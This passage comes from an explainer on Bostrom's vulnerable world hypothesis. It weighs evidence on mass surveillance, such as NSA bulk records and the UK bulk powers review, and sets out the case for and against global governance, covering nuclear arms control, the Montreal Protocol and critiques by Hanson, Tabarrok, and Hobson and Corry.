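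Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could plausibly already stabilize a considerable part of the range of type-1 vulnerabilities, and he expects better surveillance technology to extend this greatly. The claim is more convincing for weapons that take a team several months and unusual equipment to build than for "very easy nukes", which anyone could build in an afternoon and for which it is much less convincing.

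### How well has mass surveillance found rare plots?

Nobody has built anything like the High-tech Panopticon, so the closest evidence comes from much more limited programmes. In June 2013 the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. President Obama defended the NSA's surveillance programmes by saying the information had averted at least 50 threats.

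Bergen, Sterman and colleagues tested such claims against the public record in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014). They listed 225 people linked to al-Qaeda or its ideology, nearly all of whom had faced terrorism charges in the United States since September 2001, and looked for what had started each investigation.

| What started the investigation | Share of the 225 people |
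|---|---|
| Tip from family or the local community | 17.8% |
| Informant | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others, not the NSA | 8.0% |
| NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad | 4.4% |
| NSA bulk phone records | At most 1.8% |
| Other known methods | 10.6% |
| Unclear from public records | 27.6% |
| Nothing before a violent incident | 5.3% |

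The 1.8 per cent consists of four men in a single case, in which a San Diego taxi driver sent 8,500 dollars to the Somali group al-Shabaab and no attack was planned. Officials said that bulk records saved valuable time, but the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before it started investigating the driver and tapping his phone. Bergen and colleagues argue that counterterrorism officials' main problem was failing to understand and share the information they already had, rather than having too little of it. For example, officials knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001 that two of the hijackers were in the United States.

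The NSA might have contributed in secret to the unclear cases. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog with access to classified documents, came to much the same conclusion. Its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) that the board had not found one case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made "a concrete difference in the outcome". The board also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. The sociologist Kurzman (2013) had already judged that mass databases prevented only a small proportion of plots, and found no American case in which they had stopped one at the last minute.

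British evidence is more favourable. Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) examined four powers that let the intelligence agencies collect data in bulk. He and his team studied about 60 detailed cases and questioned some 85 intelligence officials, partly about whether other methods could have achieved the same results. They found a "proven operational case" for three of the powers and a distinct but not yet proven one for the fourth, which involves hacking into equipment. Alternative methods, where they existed, were often slower, more dangerous or less effective. HuffPost UK's *Bulk Data Collection By Spy Agencies Has 'Clear Operational Purpose'* reports that the review found that intercepting communications from people outside Britain had played an important part in preventing bomb attacks and rescuing hostages.

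The American and British findings are more compatible than they seem. The American studies found almost no value in one set of domestic phone records, whereas the British powers covered much more, including the contents of messages. Bergen and colleagues also found that surveillance of foreigners abroad had contributed to more cases than the phone records had. But the agencies chose the cases that Anderson studied. A set of successes can show that bulk data sometimes helps, but not what proportion of plots the agencies missed.

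The phone records also don't support strong conclusions about the Panopticon, because although the NSA collected records on nearly everyone, it searched outwards from people it already suspected. Medine explains that analysts began with a number they already had grounds to connect with terrorism, then looked at its contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn. If each phone had 100 contacts, this would bring in about a million numbers. A loner with no suspicious contacts would not have shown up. The freedom tag could detect him by what he did with his hands, though nobody knows how reliably.

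Of the 225 people, 12, or about 5 per cent, were involved in violence before the authorities stopped them. This is the closest the evidence comes to an overall failure rate, but it is a very crude measure, since many of the others, like the taxi driver, had not planned an attack. The rate among serious attackers was presumably higher. Even at 5 per cent, more than 400 of the 8,200 attackers in the illustrative example would get through. Existing methods have been good enough for societies that can survive an occasional attack, but they fall far short of what a type-1 vulnerability would require.

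### Type-2b: mostly unnecessary

In a type-2b case, the authorities do not usually have to stop people in advance. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to build up, that governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and that it does not matter if a few of them escape.

In the earlier example, a damaging action saves each person 100 dollars a year, but if everyone does it, each loses 7,500 dollars. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, any fine above 1,000 dollars outweighs the saving on average, so someone who only wants to save money has no reason to take the action. If 1 per cent of people still do it, the average loss is 75 dollars a year, or about half a per cent of income. By contrast, if 1 per cent of the 8,200 type-1 attackers succeeded, they would destroy 82 cities, or civilization itself if one successful attack were enough to end it.

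Governments can tax coal at the mine and oil at the refinery, or inspect the factories that make a harmful chemical, so they may not have to watch individuals. Closer monitoring becomes useful only when the damaging behaviour is very hard to observe, for instance if every household could secretly make the chemical. Even then, random inspections with heavy fines might be enough.

Bostrom's main exception is the "runaway mob", which kills anyone it meets who refuses to join and so keeps growing. He compares it to a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak. This is a type-2b danger because the members need no unusual motives. Many may join only out of fear, and each new member makes refusing more dangerous for the next person.

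Suppose a mob starts with 100 people and doubles every day. After three days it has 800 members, which a police force could probably handle. After ten days it has about 100,000, and after twenty about 100 million. Punishing the members afterwards is no longer realistic, because there may be no police force left strong enough to do it. So the authorities have to act in the first few days, when good surveillance would be very useful.

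A real mob would run into obstacles such as armies, distance and food shortages long before it reached 100 million people. Bostrom worries that new technology could remove such obstacles. Many states already struggle to control organized crime, and he imagines an invention, perhaps a clever system of cryptographic incentives, that makes criminal enterprises much easier to expand. A scheme that automatically paid anyone who committed a certain crime, for example, might have no leader for the police to arrest. States might then need unprecedented powers of surveillance to contain such crime.

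### Type-2a: little help, and possibly harm

Surveillance of citizens does not remove a government's reasons for attacking another country. In the earlier first-strike example, a government does better by striking first if it thinks its enemy is more than 20 per cent likely to attack, and even complete surveillance of its own citizens would not change that.

A state's tighter control over its own population may even make war worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. A government that could detect every draft dodger and silence every protest would find it easier to start and sustain a war.

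On the other hand, surveillance could make arms-reduction treaties and non-aggression pacts easier to verify. If two governments let each other check what their weapons scientists and missile crews were doing, each might lower its estimate of the chance of attack from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. In the first-strike example, that would make waiting the better choice. But inspectors would have to avoid revealing where each side kept its retaliatory weapons. Bostrom thinks that without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger domestic surveillance is at least as likely to create or worsen type-2a vulnerabilities as to stabilize them.

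Surveillance is more useful when the powerful actors are not states. If two companies in one country are racing to release a dangerous technology, their government can forbid the release and monitor both companies. This removes each company's fear that the other will cheat, although it does nothing about a competitor abroad. Monitoring could also help stop a fanatical officer from launching a missile without orders, though that case is closer to a type-1 vulnerability.

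### Type-0: no plot to detect

In a type-0 case, nobody is planning anything that the authorities would want to stop. If a particle accelerator were about to destroy the Earth, the physicists' tags would show them doing their jobs, so the software would not send an alert.

Monitoring the effects of a technology can be more useful than watching the people who use it. If a widely used chemical were slowly poisoning everyone, good health records might reveal the pattern while there was still time to stop using it. This kind of monitoring requires medical and environmental data rather than cameras for spotting suspicious behaviour, and it cannot help if the first experiment is itself catastrophic.

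## Against which types does global governance help?

Bostrom thinks that protecting countries from one another requires global governance strong enough to work even when some states have powerful reasons to break an agreement or refuse to sign it. Surveillance can stop a citizen from building a bomb, but it does not protect a country from other governments.

### Type-2a: dangers no state can remove at home

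In the safe-first-strike scenario, two governments with perfect control of their own territory would still have reasons to attack each other. Both would be better off if neither could attack, but neither government could ensure this alone.

Bostrom says the solution "becomes trivial" with effective global governance, because a global body can forbid every state to use the technology destructively. He says the body could enforce this by ordering all states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and giving inspectors whatever powers they needed to make sure nobody built new ones. Or it could keep some nuclear weapons of its own, as protection against any state that tried to rearm.

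Inspection has to become stricter as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden bombs would make little difference today, when the world has about 12,000, but they would give their owner a monopoly if every other state had disarmed. Current estimates are far too inaccurate to rule out a hidden stockpile that small. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the number closer to 4,400. The difference is larger than India's arsenal, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates at 190 warheads. Inspectors who could enter any building would do much better, but they would still have to find the last few bombs in a very large country.

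A global arsenal would make cheating less tempting, since a state with ten hidden bombs would still face retaliation. Russell made a similar proposal in 1945, calling for an international body that alone held atomic weapons. But in the safe-first-strike scenario, weapons are easy to find and destroy, including the global body's. The body would have to spread its weapons over many more sites than a cheating state could hit with its hidden bombs.

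Bostrom adds that an agreement on total nuclear disarmament might have to cover conventional forces too. Otherwise a country that relies on nuclear weapons to deter a neighbour with a bigger army would give up its main protection.

Global governance would also help in a race to launch a dangerous technology. In the earlier example, two developers could avoid nine tenths of the danger if both committed to waiting, and a body with power over both could enforce that commitment.

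### Type-2b: free riders

A government with perfect surveillance could enforce any environmental law it chose to pass, but it might not choose to pass one. Suppose there are 50 identical countries. Cutting a pollutant costs a country 20 billion dollars and does 500 billion dollars' worth of good, spread evenly over all 50, so the country itself gets back only 10 billion. If it acts alone, it loses 10 billion. If all 50 act, each gains

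50 × 10 − 20 = 480 billion dollars.

But a country that does nothing while the other 49 make the cut gains 490 billion, so every country would like an agreement but would prefer to stay out of it.

Bostrom's remedy is an institution that could compel every state to do its part. In this example it would not need much force, because any penalty above 10 billion dollars, perhaps through trade restrictions, would make joining the better choice. Such penalties are much less useful in a type-2a case, because a government that fears destruction will not disarm to avoid a tariff.

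### Type-1: the state that refuses to police

Preventive policing protects the world from a type-1 vulnerability only if enough states adopt it. Bostrom imagines a pathogen so powerful that a single malicious release could kill billions. A country might decline to monitor its citizens because it values their freedom or because its constitution guarantees their privacy. He compares such a country, however admirably governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other states would have good grounds for complaint.

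If one person in a million would use the pathogen, a country of ten million people contains about ten potential attackers, and one is enough. Voluntary cooperation would then have to be nearly unanimous. Even if each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99 per cent chance of adopting effective policing, the chance that all of them would do so is

0.99^193 ≈ 14%.

The case for compulsion is weaker when each attacker can destroy only one city. The same ten attackers would then kill about 15 million people, which would be horrifying but only about an eightieth of the threshold for devastation. To reach the threshold, countries with a combined population of around 800 million would have to refuse, assuming the others stopped all their own attackers. The threshold could still be reached if attackers moved to wherever the police were weakest, since a small country might then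 shelter far more than its share.

### Policing, governance or both?

Some vulnerabilities therefore require only one of the two capacities. Others require both, because individuals can do harm in ways that are hard to regulate and states may have reasons not to regulate them.

| Situation | What would stabilize it |
|---|---|
| Easy nukes, if every government is willing and able to police its citizens | Preventive policing alone |
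| Safe first strike | Global governance alone |
| Worse global warming, if governments can easily tax or fine polluters | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| A pathogen that one person could use to kill billions, if some governments refuse to monitor their citizens | Both |
| A climate-wrecking chemical that any household can make in secret, if some governments prefer to free-ride | Both |
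| Surprising strangelets | Neither |

Bostrom claims that preventive policing and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities", so that research could safely continue even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He concedes in a note that either could make the other harder to achieve. For example, a global body might adopt privacy rules that prevented its members from policing their citizens closely enough.

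### Type-0: more scrutiny

Coordination alone would not prevent a type-0 disaster, as the accelerator example showed, but a global body could require more scrutiny than usual.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a fatal danger depends on unknown physics, in which case every review will miss it. Otherwise, each review has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing it. A single review then misses the danger 14.5 per cent of the time. If the body required three reviews by separate teams, all three would miss it about 5.1 per cent of the time. A hundred reviews would hardly lower this figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unknown physics. The body would also have to require these reviews for every technology that might be dangerous, which would delay many harmless ones.

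### Is the argument true by definition?

Global governance prevents a safe first strike partly because of how Bostrom defines it. He defines it as the capacity to solve such problems reliably, so a body that fails to solve them lacks that capacity by definition.

The argument is still informative because it shows what a type-2a case lacks and why better policing would not supply it. The capacity Bostrom calls for is also fairly narrow. It has to cover matters such as wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction and the worst tragedies of the commons, but states could go on disagreeing about everything else. The argument leaves open whether any institution could have even this narrow capacity.

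One reason for doubt is that creating the institution is itself a coordination problem. States would have to give up weapons, or control over them, while they still distrusted each other, and a state that feared a first strike would be the least willing to do so first. Bostrom advises using periods of relative peace to build stronger ways of settling international disputes. This is sensible because rivals are more likely to agree before a new technology has given one of them an advantage, although peace also makes the task seem less urgent.

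### What has nuclear arms control achieved?

The most ambitious attempt at global control of nuclear weapons was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. According to Bostrom, most of the scientists who had worked on the bomb favoured proposals of this kind, but they had little power by then. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first and would not surrender its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

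Later agreements were more modest. They began with SALT I in 1972 and placed limits on American and Soviet weapons without taking them away. Arsenals have shrunk enormously since the peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986. In January 2026 the United States had 5,042 warheads and Russia had 5,420, by SIPRI's estimate, which is a fall of

1 − 10,462/70,000 ≈ 85%.

Much of this reduction came after the Cold War had ended, when the two sides had less to fear from each other.

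The nine nuclear-armed states have about 12,187 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 of these are on ballistic missiles at high alert. In the earlier calculation for easy nukes, 800 bombs were enough to devastate civilization if each killed 1.5 million people. Many real warheads would be aimed at military targets and kill fewer people, but the arsenals are probably still large enough to devastate civilization. A smaller total does not necessarily make a first strike less tempting, because small arsenals are easier to destroy, as Schelling showed with his missile arithmetic.

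The decline in the number of nuclear warheads may also be about to end. The total fell by only 54 in the year to January 2026, and Kristensen and Korda say it is falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. Estimated military stockpiles, which exclude retired warheads, grew by about 130, partly because of a reassessment of Russia's forces.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. President Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year if Washington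 did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused.

The American objection had some merit. New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or any of China's, and an American official quoted in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia replied that Britain and France should be included too. China has about 620 warheads, an eighth as many as the United States, and experts think it is unlikely to accept limits while it is expanding its arsenal.

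The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said Russia and the US had agreed that talks should start as soon as possible (WSOC-TV, *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*). Almost eight months later, its spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The director of SIPRI (2026) writes that the framework for strategic nuclear arms control "has collapsed".

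Global governance in Bostrom's sense would have had to prevent Russia from suspending its participation in the treaty, China from staying out, and the United States from letting it lapse. Such treaties can reduce a danger while governments want them to, but a type-2a vulnerability is most dangerous when governments stop wanting to cooperate.

Bostrom thinks civilization's survival would be insecure if it depended on governments cooperating against a threat worse than nuclear war. An optimist might expect them to cooperate, on the grounds that the nuclear risk was never high enough to make them act. But the superpowers accepted that the nuclear threat was real, and they could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons, although Bostrom notes that they might then have spent more on conventional forces. A worse technology could also make cooperation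 harder, because a state might gain even more by breaking an agreement.

### Why was ozone easier than climate?

The best evidence for optimism is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reported that 183 countries had ratified it and that global emissions of the chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty, did much worse. The United States rejected it, developing countries such as China had no obligation to cut emissions, and many countries with obligations were not meeting them.

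In both cases countries had to cooperate to solve a global problem, but their incentives were very different. American officials estimated that ozone depletion would cause more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and that preventing it would be cheap by comparison. Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had. Influential studies of Kyoto suggested that the United States would lose even if every country complied.

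Cheap substitutes were a large part of why countries could agree to limit CFCs. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, dismissed the danger as speculative in the 1970s but supported an international freeze by 1986, when the industry had made progress on safe replacements. Americans had more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays after the first warnings, partly because they could easily imagine getting skin cancer and had little need for spray cans.

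In the example of 50 countries, suppose a substitute reduces the cost of each country's cut from 20 billion dollars to 5 billion. Each country still gets back 10 billion from its own cut, so it gains 5 billion by acting alone and has no reason to free-ride. Real countries differed, and some resisted. Britain, which exported CFCs, was one of the European countries that initially opposed controls. DuPont also warned that production might move to countries outside the agreement. Sunstein notes that the economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on this problem and on enforcement. The protocol did restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

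Magraw (2008) replies that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. Ozone depletion was also easier to address because governments had to change a few industries, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, transport, factories and farms.

The Montreal Protocol shows that nearly every country can keep an agreement. It is weak evidence that they could handle a severe type-2b vulnerability, because the largest user of CFCs had good reasons to give them up anyway. Most of those reasons are gone in Bostrom's counterfactual, where CFCs are far more useful to industry and the damage appears late. Climate diplomacy is a closer comparison. Projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement, but the United States has withdrawn from it and nobody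 could make it stay.

### Could one superpower do it?

A single superpower could provide global governance without a world government or even a treaty. Bostrom remarks that, for the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would be enough in theory if one state became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. He adds that such dominance would presumably already amount to a weak form of global governance. Imposing a solution could be faster than negotiating one, since a few reluctant countries can delay negotiations for decades.

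Global governance could be imposed by force, which makes it easier to imagine because nobody would have to persuade every government to sign an agreement. But this also means that the vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't favor governance by consent over governance by force. Someone who prefers an international agreement needs other reasons, such as fairness or the danger of using force.

The main danger may be in a superpower's rise to dominance. Rivals who saw it happening would have a reason to attack while they still could, which would itself be a type-2a vulnerability. Barnett and Scher compare the two routes for AI. In one, countries jointly build the means to halt dangerous development. In the other, the United States races ahead and tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of war as low on the first route and high on the second. These ratings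 are their own judgements, and they favour the first route, though they concede that it would be hard to implement.

The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. During that time the United States proposed international control but did not impose it. A future monopoly might be more complete, and its owner might be more willing to use it. But no other country could stop a superpower that strong from cooling the planet for its own benefit, or from launching a technology with a 10 per cent chance of devastating civilization, even though the rest of the world would bear the risk.

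## Do the dangers of surveillance and global governance outweigh the protection?

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He thinks the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build the High-tech Panopticon or hand power to a global authority, because that would depend on matters his article does not cover.

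Bostrom says little about the drawbacks because he thinks people already understand them well, and he asks readers not to infer that he considers them weak. Better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on people whom anonymity now protects, and people who believe they are always being recorded may stop saying anything unusual. A world government might be remote and bureaucratic, and if a pernicious ideology captured it, political progress could end permanently. He also mentions benefits unrelated to black balls, such as less crime, more trust, fewer wars and lower military spending.

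Even the philosopher Michael Huemer, a well-known critic of state authority, called Bostrom's hypothesis "the strongest argument for a strong state" in 2021, according to the forum post *Mike Huemer on the Case for Tyranny*. The post describes him as interested in the idea but not ready to advocate it.

### Have critics misread Bostrom?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of how scholars study existential risk, Cremer and Kemp used Bostrom's article as an example of an argument for extreme surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state might take over. A reader objected in an online discussion that this was uncharitable, because Bostrom describes what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true and does not claim that it is true.

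The reply was that Bostrom's intentions matter less than how his readers, some of them powerful, understand him. He published in a policy journal, opened with a list of policy implications, and wrote a version for a general audience. Another participant thought he should have written either abstract philosophy, clearly labelled as such, or policy advice with a much fuller account of the dangers, including the history of totalitarian surveillance.

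Bostrom's defenders are right about what he wrote, but the critics have a point about how he presented it. In the opening list, he writes for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with type-1 black balls "would need" real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before anyone invents the dangerous technology. The list mentions none of the dangers of such surveillance, so an official who read nothing else would see only the case for it.

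A similar dispute followed a critique by Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote as if Bostrom thought that even a small probability of the hypothesis being true required watching everyone on Earth. If the reason for surveillance is proportional to that probability, a small probability gives only a small reason. Tabarrok conceded that some of his language had been sloppy, but he stood by his main claim that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe even if the world is vulnerable. That claim does not depend on what Bostrom recommends.

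### A government with no rivals

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson says it is fine to look for overlooked benefits of governance, but that somebody should also look for overlooked drawbacks. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that a rule made for an extreme case may work badly in ordinary ones. Easy nukes are an extreme case, but a surveillance system built to stop them would affect people every day.

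Hanson explains the costs of global governance in *Will World Government Rot?*. Competition from outside puts some pressure on a government to perform well. As that pressure weakens, politicians are freer to fight each other, enrich their allies, suppress dissent and entrench themselves. Global governance also creates a single point of failure, which raises the risk of a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can dislodge. Hanson adds that a world government might "rot", since some kinds of system decay with age while others improve.

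A competent world government would not necessarily be safer than an incompetent one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world government that adopts futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies through betting markets, and ties it to goals that people hold sacred. Such a government might pursue its goals very effectively, which would make matters worse if the goals were bad.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* stresses that people can now "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country. Under a world government, they would have nowhere to go. The threat of departure also gives existing governments a reason to govern well, so even people who never move would lose some protection against bad government.

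Whether it is safer to have one government or many depends on the kind of failure. Imagine ten independent blocs of countries, each with a 10 per cent chance of falling under a disastrous regime this century. The chance that all ten do so is

0.1^10 = 1 in 10 billion,

whereas a single world government would have a 10 per cent chance of taking everyone with it. But now imagine that each bloc has a 10 per cent chance of failing to stop its own type-1 attackers, and that one successful attack is fatal. The chance that all ten blocs succeed is

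0.9^10 ≈ 35%,

whereas a single system with the same failure rate would succeed 90 per cent of the time. Hanson is worried about dangers for which one surviving free society would be enough to preserve hope. Bostrom is worried about dangers for which one failure is enough to ruin everyone. Real blocs are not independent, since a tyranny can conquer its neighbours, but the contrast explains why two people can look at the same institution and reach opposite conclusions.

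Bostrom can reply that the capacity he asks for is narrow, so countries could still compete in most areas. This would preserve much of what Hanson and the Cato Institute value. The reply is incomplete, because a body strong enough to overrule any state about weapons might also be strong enough to expand its own powers.

### Choosing whom to punish

A government could misuse surveillance without becoming a dictatorship. Most people break minor laws from time to time, and the police rarely find out. If everyone wore a freedom tag, officials could choose which offenders to prosecute. Someone who committed one trivial offence a week would have 260 on record after five years. An official who wanted to silence a critic would only have to search the archive for an offence, and the prosecution would look legal.

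The obvious safeguard is to use the Panopticon's recordings only against preparations for mass destruction and to delete the rest. Bostrom's argument doesn't justify any broader use, because he argues for the capacity to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. But if the police had to ignore ordinary crime, the Panopticon would not produce the savings he expects.

The restriction would also be hard to maintain. After a child disappeared, few politicians would want to explain why detectives could not look at the recordings. Bostrom himself names public outrage over child abuse and small-scale terrorism among the things that could make surveillance more intrusive even if nobody is worried about a black ball.

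### Is freedom a better defence?

Tabarrok defends what he calls Enlightenment values: political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty promotes progress. He argues that most dangerous technologies have several possible antidotes. For example, better vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all defeat an engineered disease without anyone watching the people who might release it. If every black ball has an antidote, faster research could make the world safer by finding the antidotes sooner.

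This can be true. In an earlier example, a weapon arrives in 2030 and a complete defence in 2040, with a 10 per cent chance of devastation in each year between. Counting from 2026, the weapon is four years away and the defence fourteen. If all research went twice as fast, they would take two years and seven years. The gap would shrink from ten years to five, and the chance of surviving it would rise from 35 per cent to

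0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

A reader of Tabarrok's essay objected that discovering a defence is not the same as having one in use everywhere. If five of the fourteen years were for manufacture and distribution, which faster research does not shorten, the defence would be ready after

9/2 + 5 = 9.5 years.

The gap would then be seven and a half years and the chance of survival about 45 per cent. Faster research would still help, but much less. It would also bring forward every other dangerous invention, including any that have no antidote.

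Tabarrok answers that an antidote, as he uses the word, must be powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger even if both appear at once. If a virus costs an attacker five dollars per infection, for example, the antidote might have to be a vaccine costing one dollar per dose. But this definition makes it much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote, and Tabarrok admits that he cannot prove it to someone who thinks some technologies are incompatible with civilization in all circumstances.

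He is right that a good enough defence would close a type-1 vulnerability without surveillance. The disagreement is about the time before that defence exists, when freedom to do research does not stop an attacker who already has the weapon.

### Governments as the danger

Tabarrok's stronger argument is that many of the deadliest events in history were states killing their own people or causing famines inside their own borders. A global state might do the same on a larger scale, and nobody outside it could intervene.

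He doesn't assume that the rulers would be evil. A state that sincerely wanted to protect humanity from black balls would have to stay in power to do so, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and find scapegoats. It might also block harmless inventions because they could make a new group rich enough to demand a share of power. It would want better weapons than any potential rebel, so it might end up looking for black balls itself. If its rulers cared mainly about their own interests, they might even benefit from a disaster that killed billions of other people.

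A government that has the power to solve a problem may also lack the will to do it. Tabarrok points out that many governments subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming, although they could stop without anyone else's agreement. He sees no reason to expect better of a world government, which could spread the burden of a bad policy over billions of people who would each hardly notice it.

Bostrom points out that a ruler with an all-powerful AI police force would have less need to kill people. This somewhat eases the worry about mass murder, but not the worry about tyranny, because the same police force would make the ruler impossible to remove.

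The historical evidence favours Tabarrok, since governments have killed millions of their own citizens and no small group has come close. However, small groups have lacked the means, so this history does not show how many people they would kill with a type-1 technology. It does show that any estimate of a surveillance state's benefits should count the people the state might kill as well as those it might save.

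### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) question whether people should treat humanity's survival as a security matter at all. They draw on securitisation theory, a school of thought in international relations about what happens when someone declares that something valuable, usually a nation, faces a threat to its existence. If others accept the declaration, measures they would normally reject begin to look legitimate.

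To protect humanity, someone has to decide what its interests are. Hobson and Corry fear that this decision will fall to "a global security elite" and that powerful countries will present their own interests as everyone's. They note that people have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization, and often excluded others from both. Talk of a single humanity can also hide that some people cause far more of the danger than others, and that some are far more exposed to it.

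Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and imminent, like a plotter with a bomb, from a risk, which is a condition that makes future harm possible, like widespread knowledge of how to build one. A state that protects its people from a threat can relax once the threat has gone, but there is always some further risk to reduce. They regard the vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where continually trying to reduce risk may lead. They cite Cremer and Kemp for the related complaint that Bostrom conflates risk and security.

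Bostrom's Panopticon would watch everyone on the grounds that anyone might become a plotter. Bostrom could answer that he wants to suppress only what nearly everyone opposes, so an elite could not use the system against its own enemies. But he adds that a very large majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should oppose it too, which seems to mean that powerful people's opinions count for more. The system might therefore fail to suppress something dangerous that an army or a large company wanted to do.

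It is less clear what Hobson and Corry would do if a type-1 weapon existed. People in poor countries would need protection from easy nukes as much as anyone else, whoever claimed to speak for them. So the objection is more useful as advice about who should control a protective system than as a reason never to have one.

### Why not wait?

Bostrom doubts that surveillance and global governance can safely wait until a definite danger appears, because there may not be enough time to put them in place. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build, and winning political support would take longer. A type-1 vulnerability might come with far less warning. In his example, a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and a blogger is now explaining how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities might then have only "hours or days" to act.

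International agreements are slow too. Governments have to understand the problem, negotiate a solution and set up institutions, and one country may change its mind while another is still deciding. Bostrom says the time between a danger becoming clear to everyone and protections being needed could even be negative, if people deny that the danger is real or if nobody can explain it publicly without spreading dangerous information.

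Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it idle. A state that did this would have the capacity for preventive policing, so one part of the semi-anarchic default condition would no longer apply. Its citizens would still keep much of their privacy until an emergency.

The argument is persuasive only for some type-1 vulnerabilities. If a weapon takes a team a year to build, the authorities have at least that long to act after the method leaks. They could also gain time with cruder measures, such as closing laboratories or restricting equipment sales. A standby system is most valuable against a weapon that many people could make within days, but the earlier calculations showed that even constant surveillance might fail to stop all of them.

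### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for the danger of a standby system. All the machinery of a police state would be in place, and a bad government would only have to switch it on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the rules for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove and would still be there if malicious, panicking or overconfident people came to power.

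This risk builds up even if no black ball ever appears. If there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that somebody will seize an idle system and use it to establish a tyranny, the chance over 50 years is

1 − (499/500)^50 ≈ 9.5%.

Bostrom replies that a project that risks totalitarianism does not necessarily increase the total risk of it. If nobody builds a surveillance system carefully in calm times, a frightened government may build one carelessly in a crisis. Even without a crisis, society may drift towards total surveillance because monitoring is convenient for advertisers, shops, app makers and authoritarian rulers, so the choice might be between a system with safeguards and one without them.

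How good this reply is depends on how likely the crisis is. Suppose that a system built in a crisis would have a 30 per cent chance of leading to tyranny, and that a calm project would have a 10 per cent chance. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a crisis will come, the risk from waiting is

0.4 × 30% = 12%,

so the calm project is safer. If the chance of a crisis is only 20 per cent, the risk from waiting is 6 per cent, and the calm project makes tyranny more likely. On these figures, the calm project is safer only if the chance of a crisis is more than one in three.

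The case for building a surveillance system with safeguards before a crisis assumes that the safeguards would remain once the crisis began. A frightened government might instead remove them, which would be much quicker than building a new system. The earlier project would then have supplied most of the equipment for the worse system it was meant to prevent.

Bostrom adds that giving civilization a general ability to survive type-1 threats might be worth even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism.

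### Can good design prevent abuse?

A standby system would be safer if it were designed so that no single person or agency could misuse it, an approach Bostrom calls "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to approve the system before it could operate, and decision-makers would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. He suggests that clever institutional rules, machine learning and cryptography might together make the system very effective at its official job and hard to use for other purposes.

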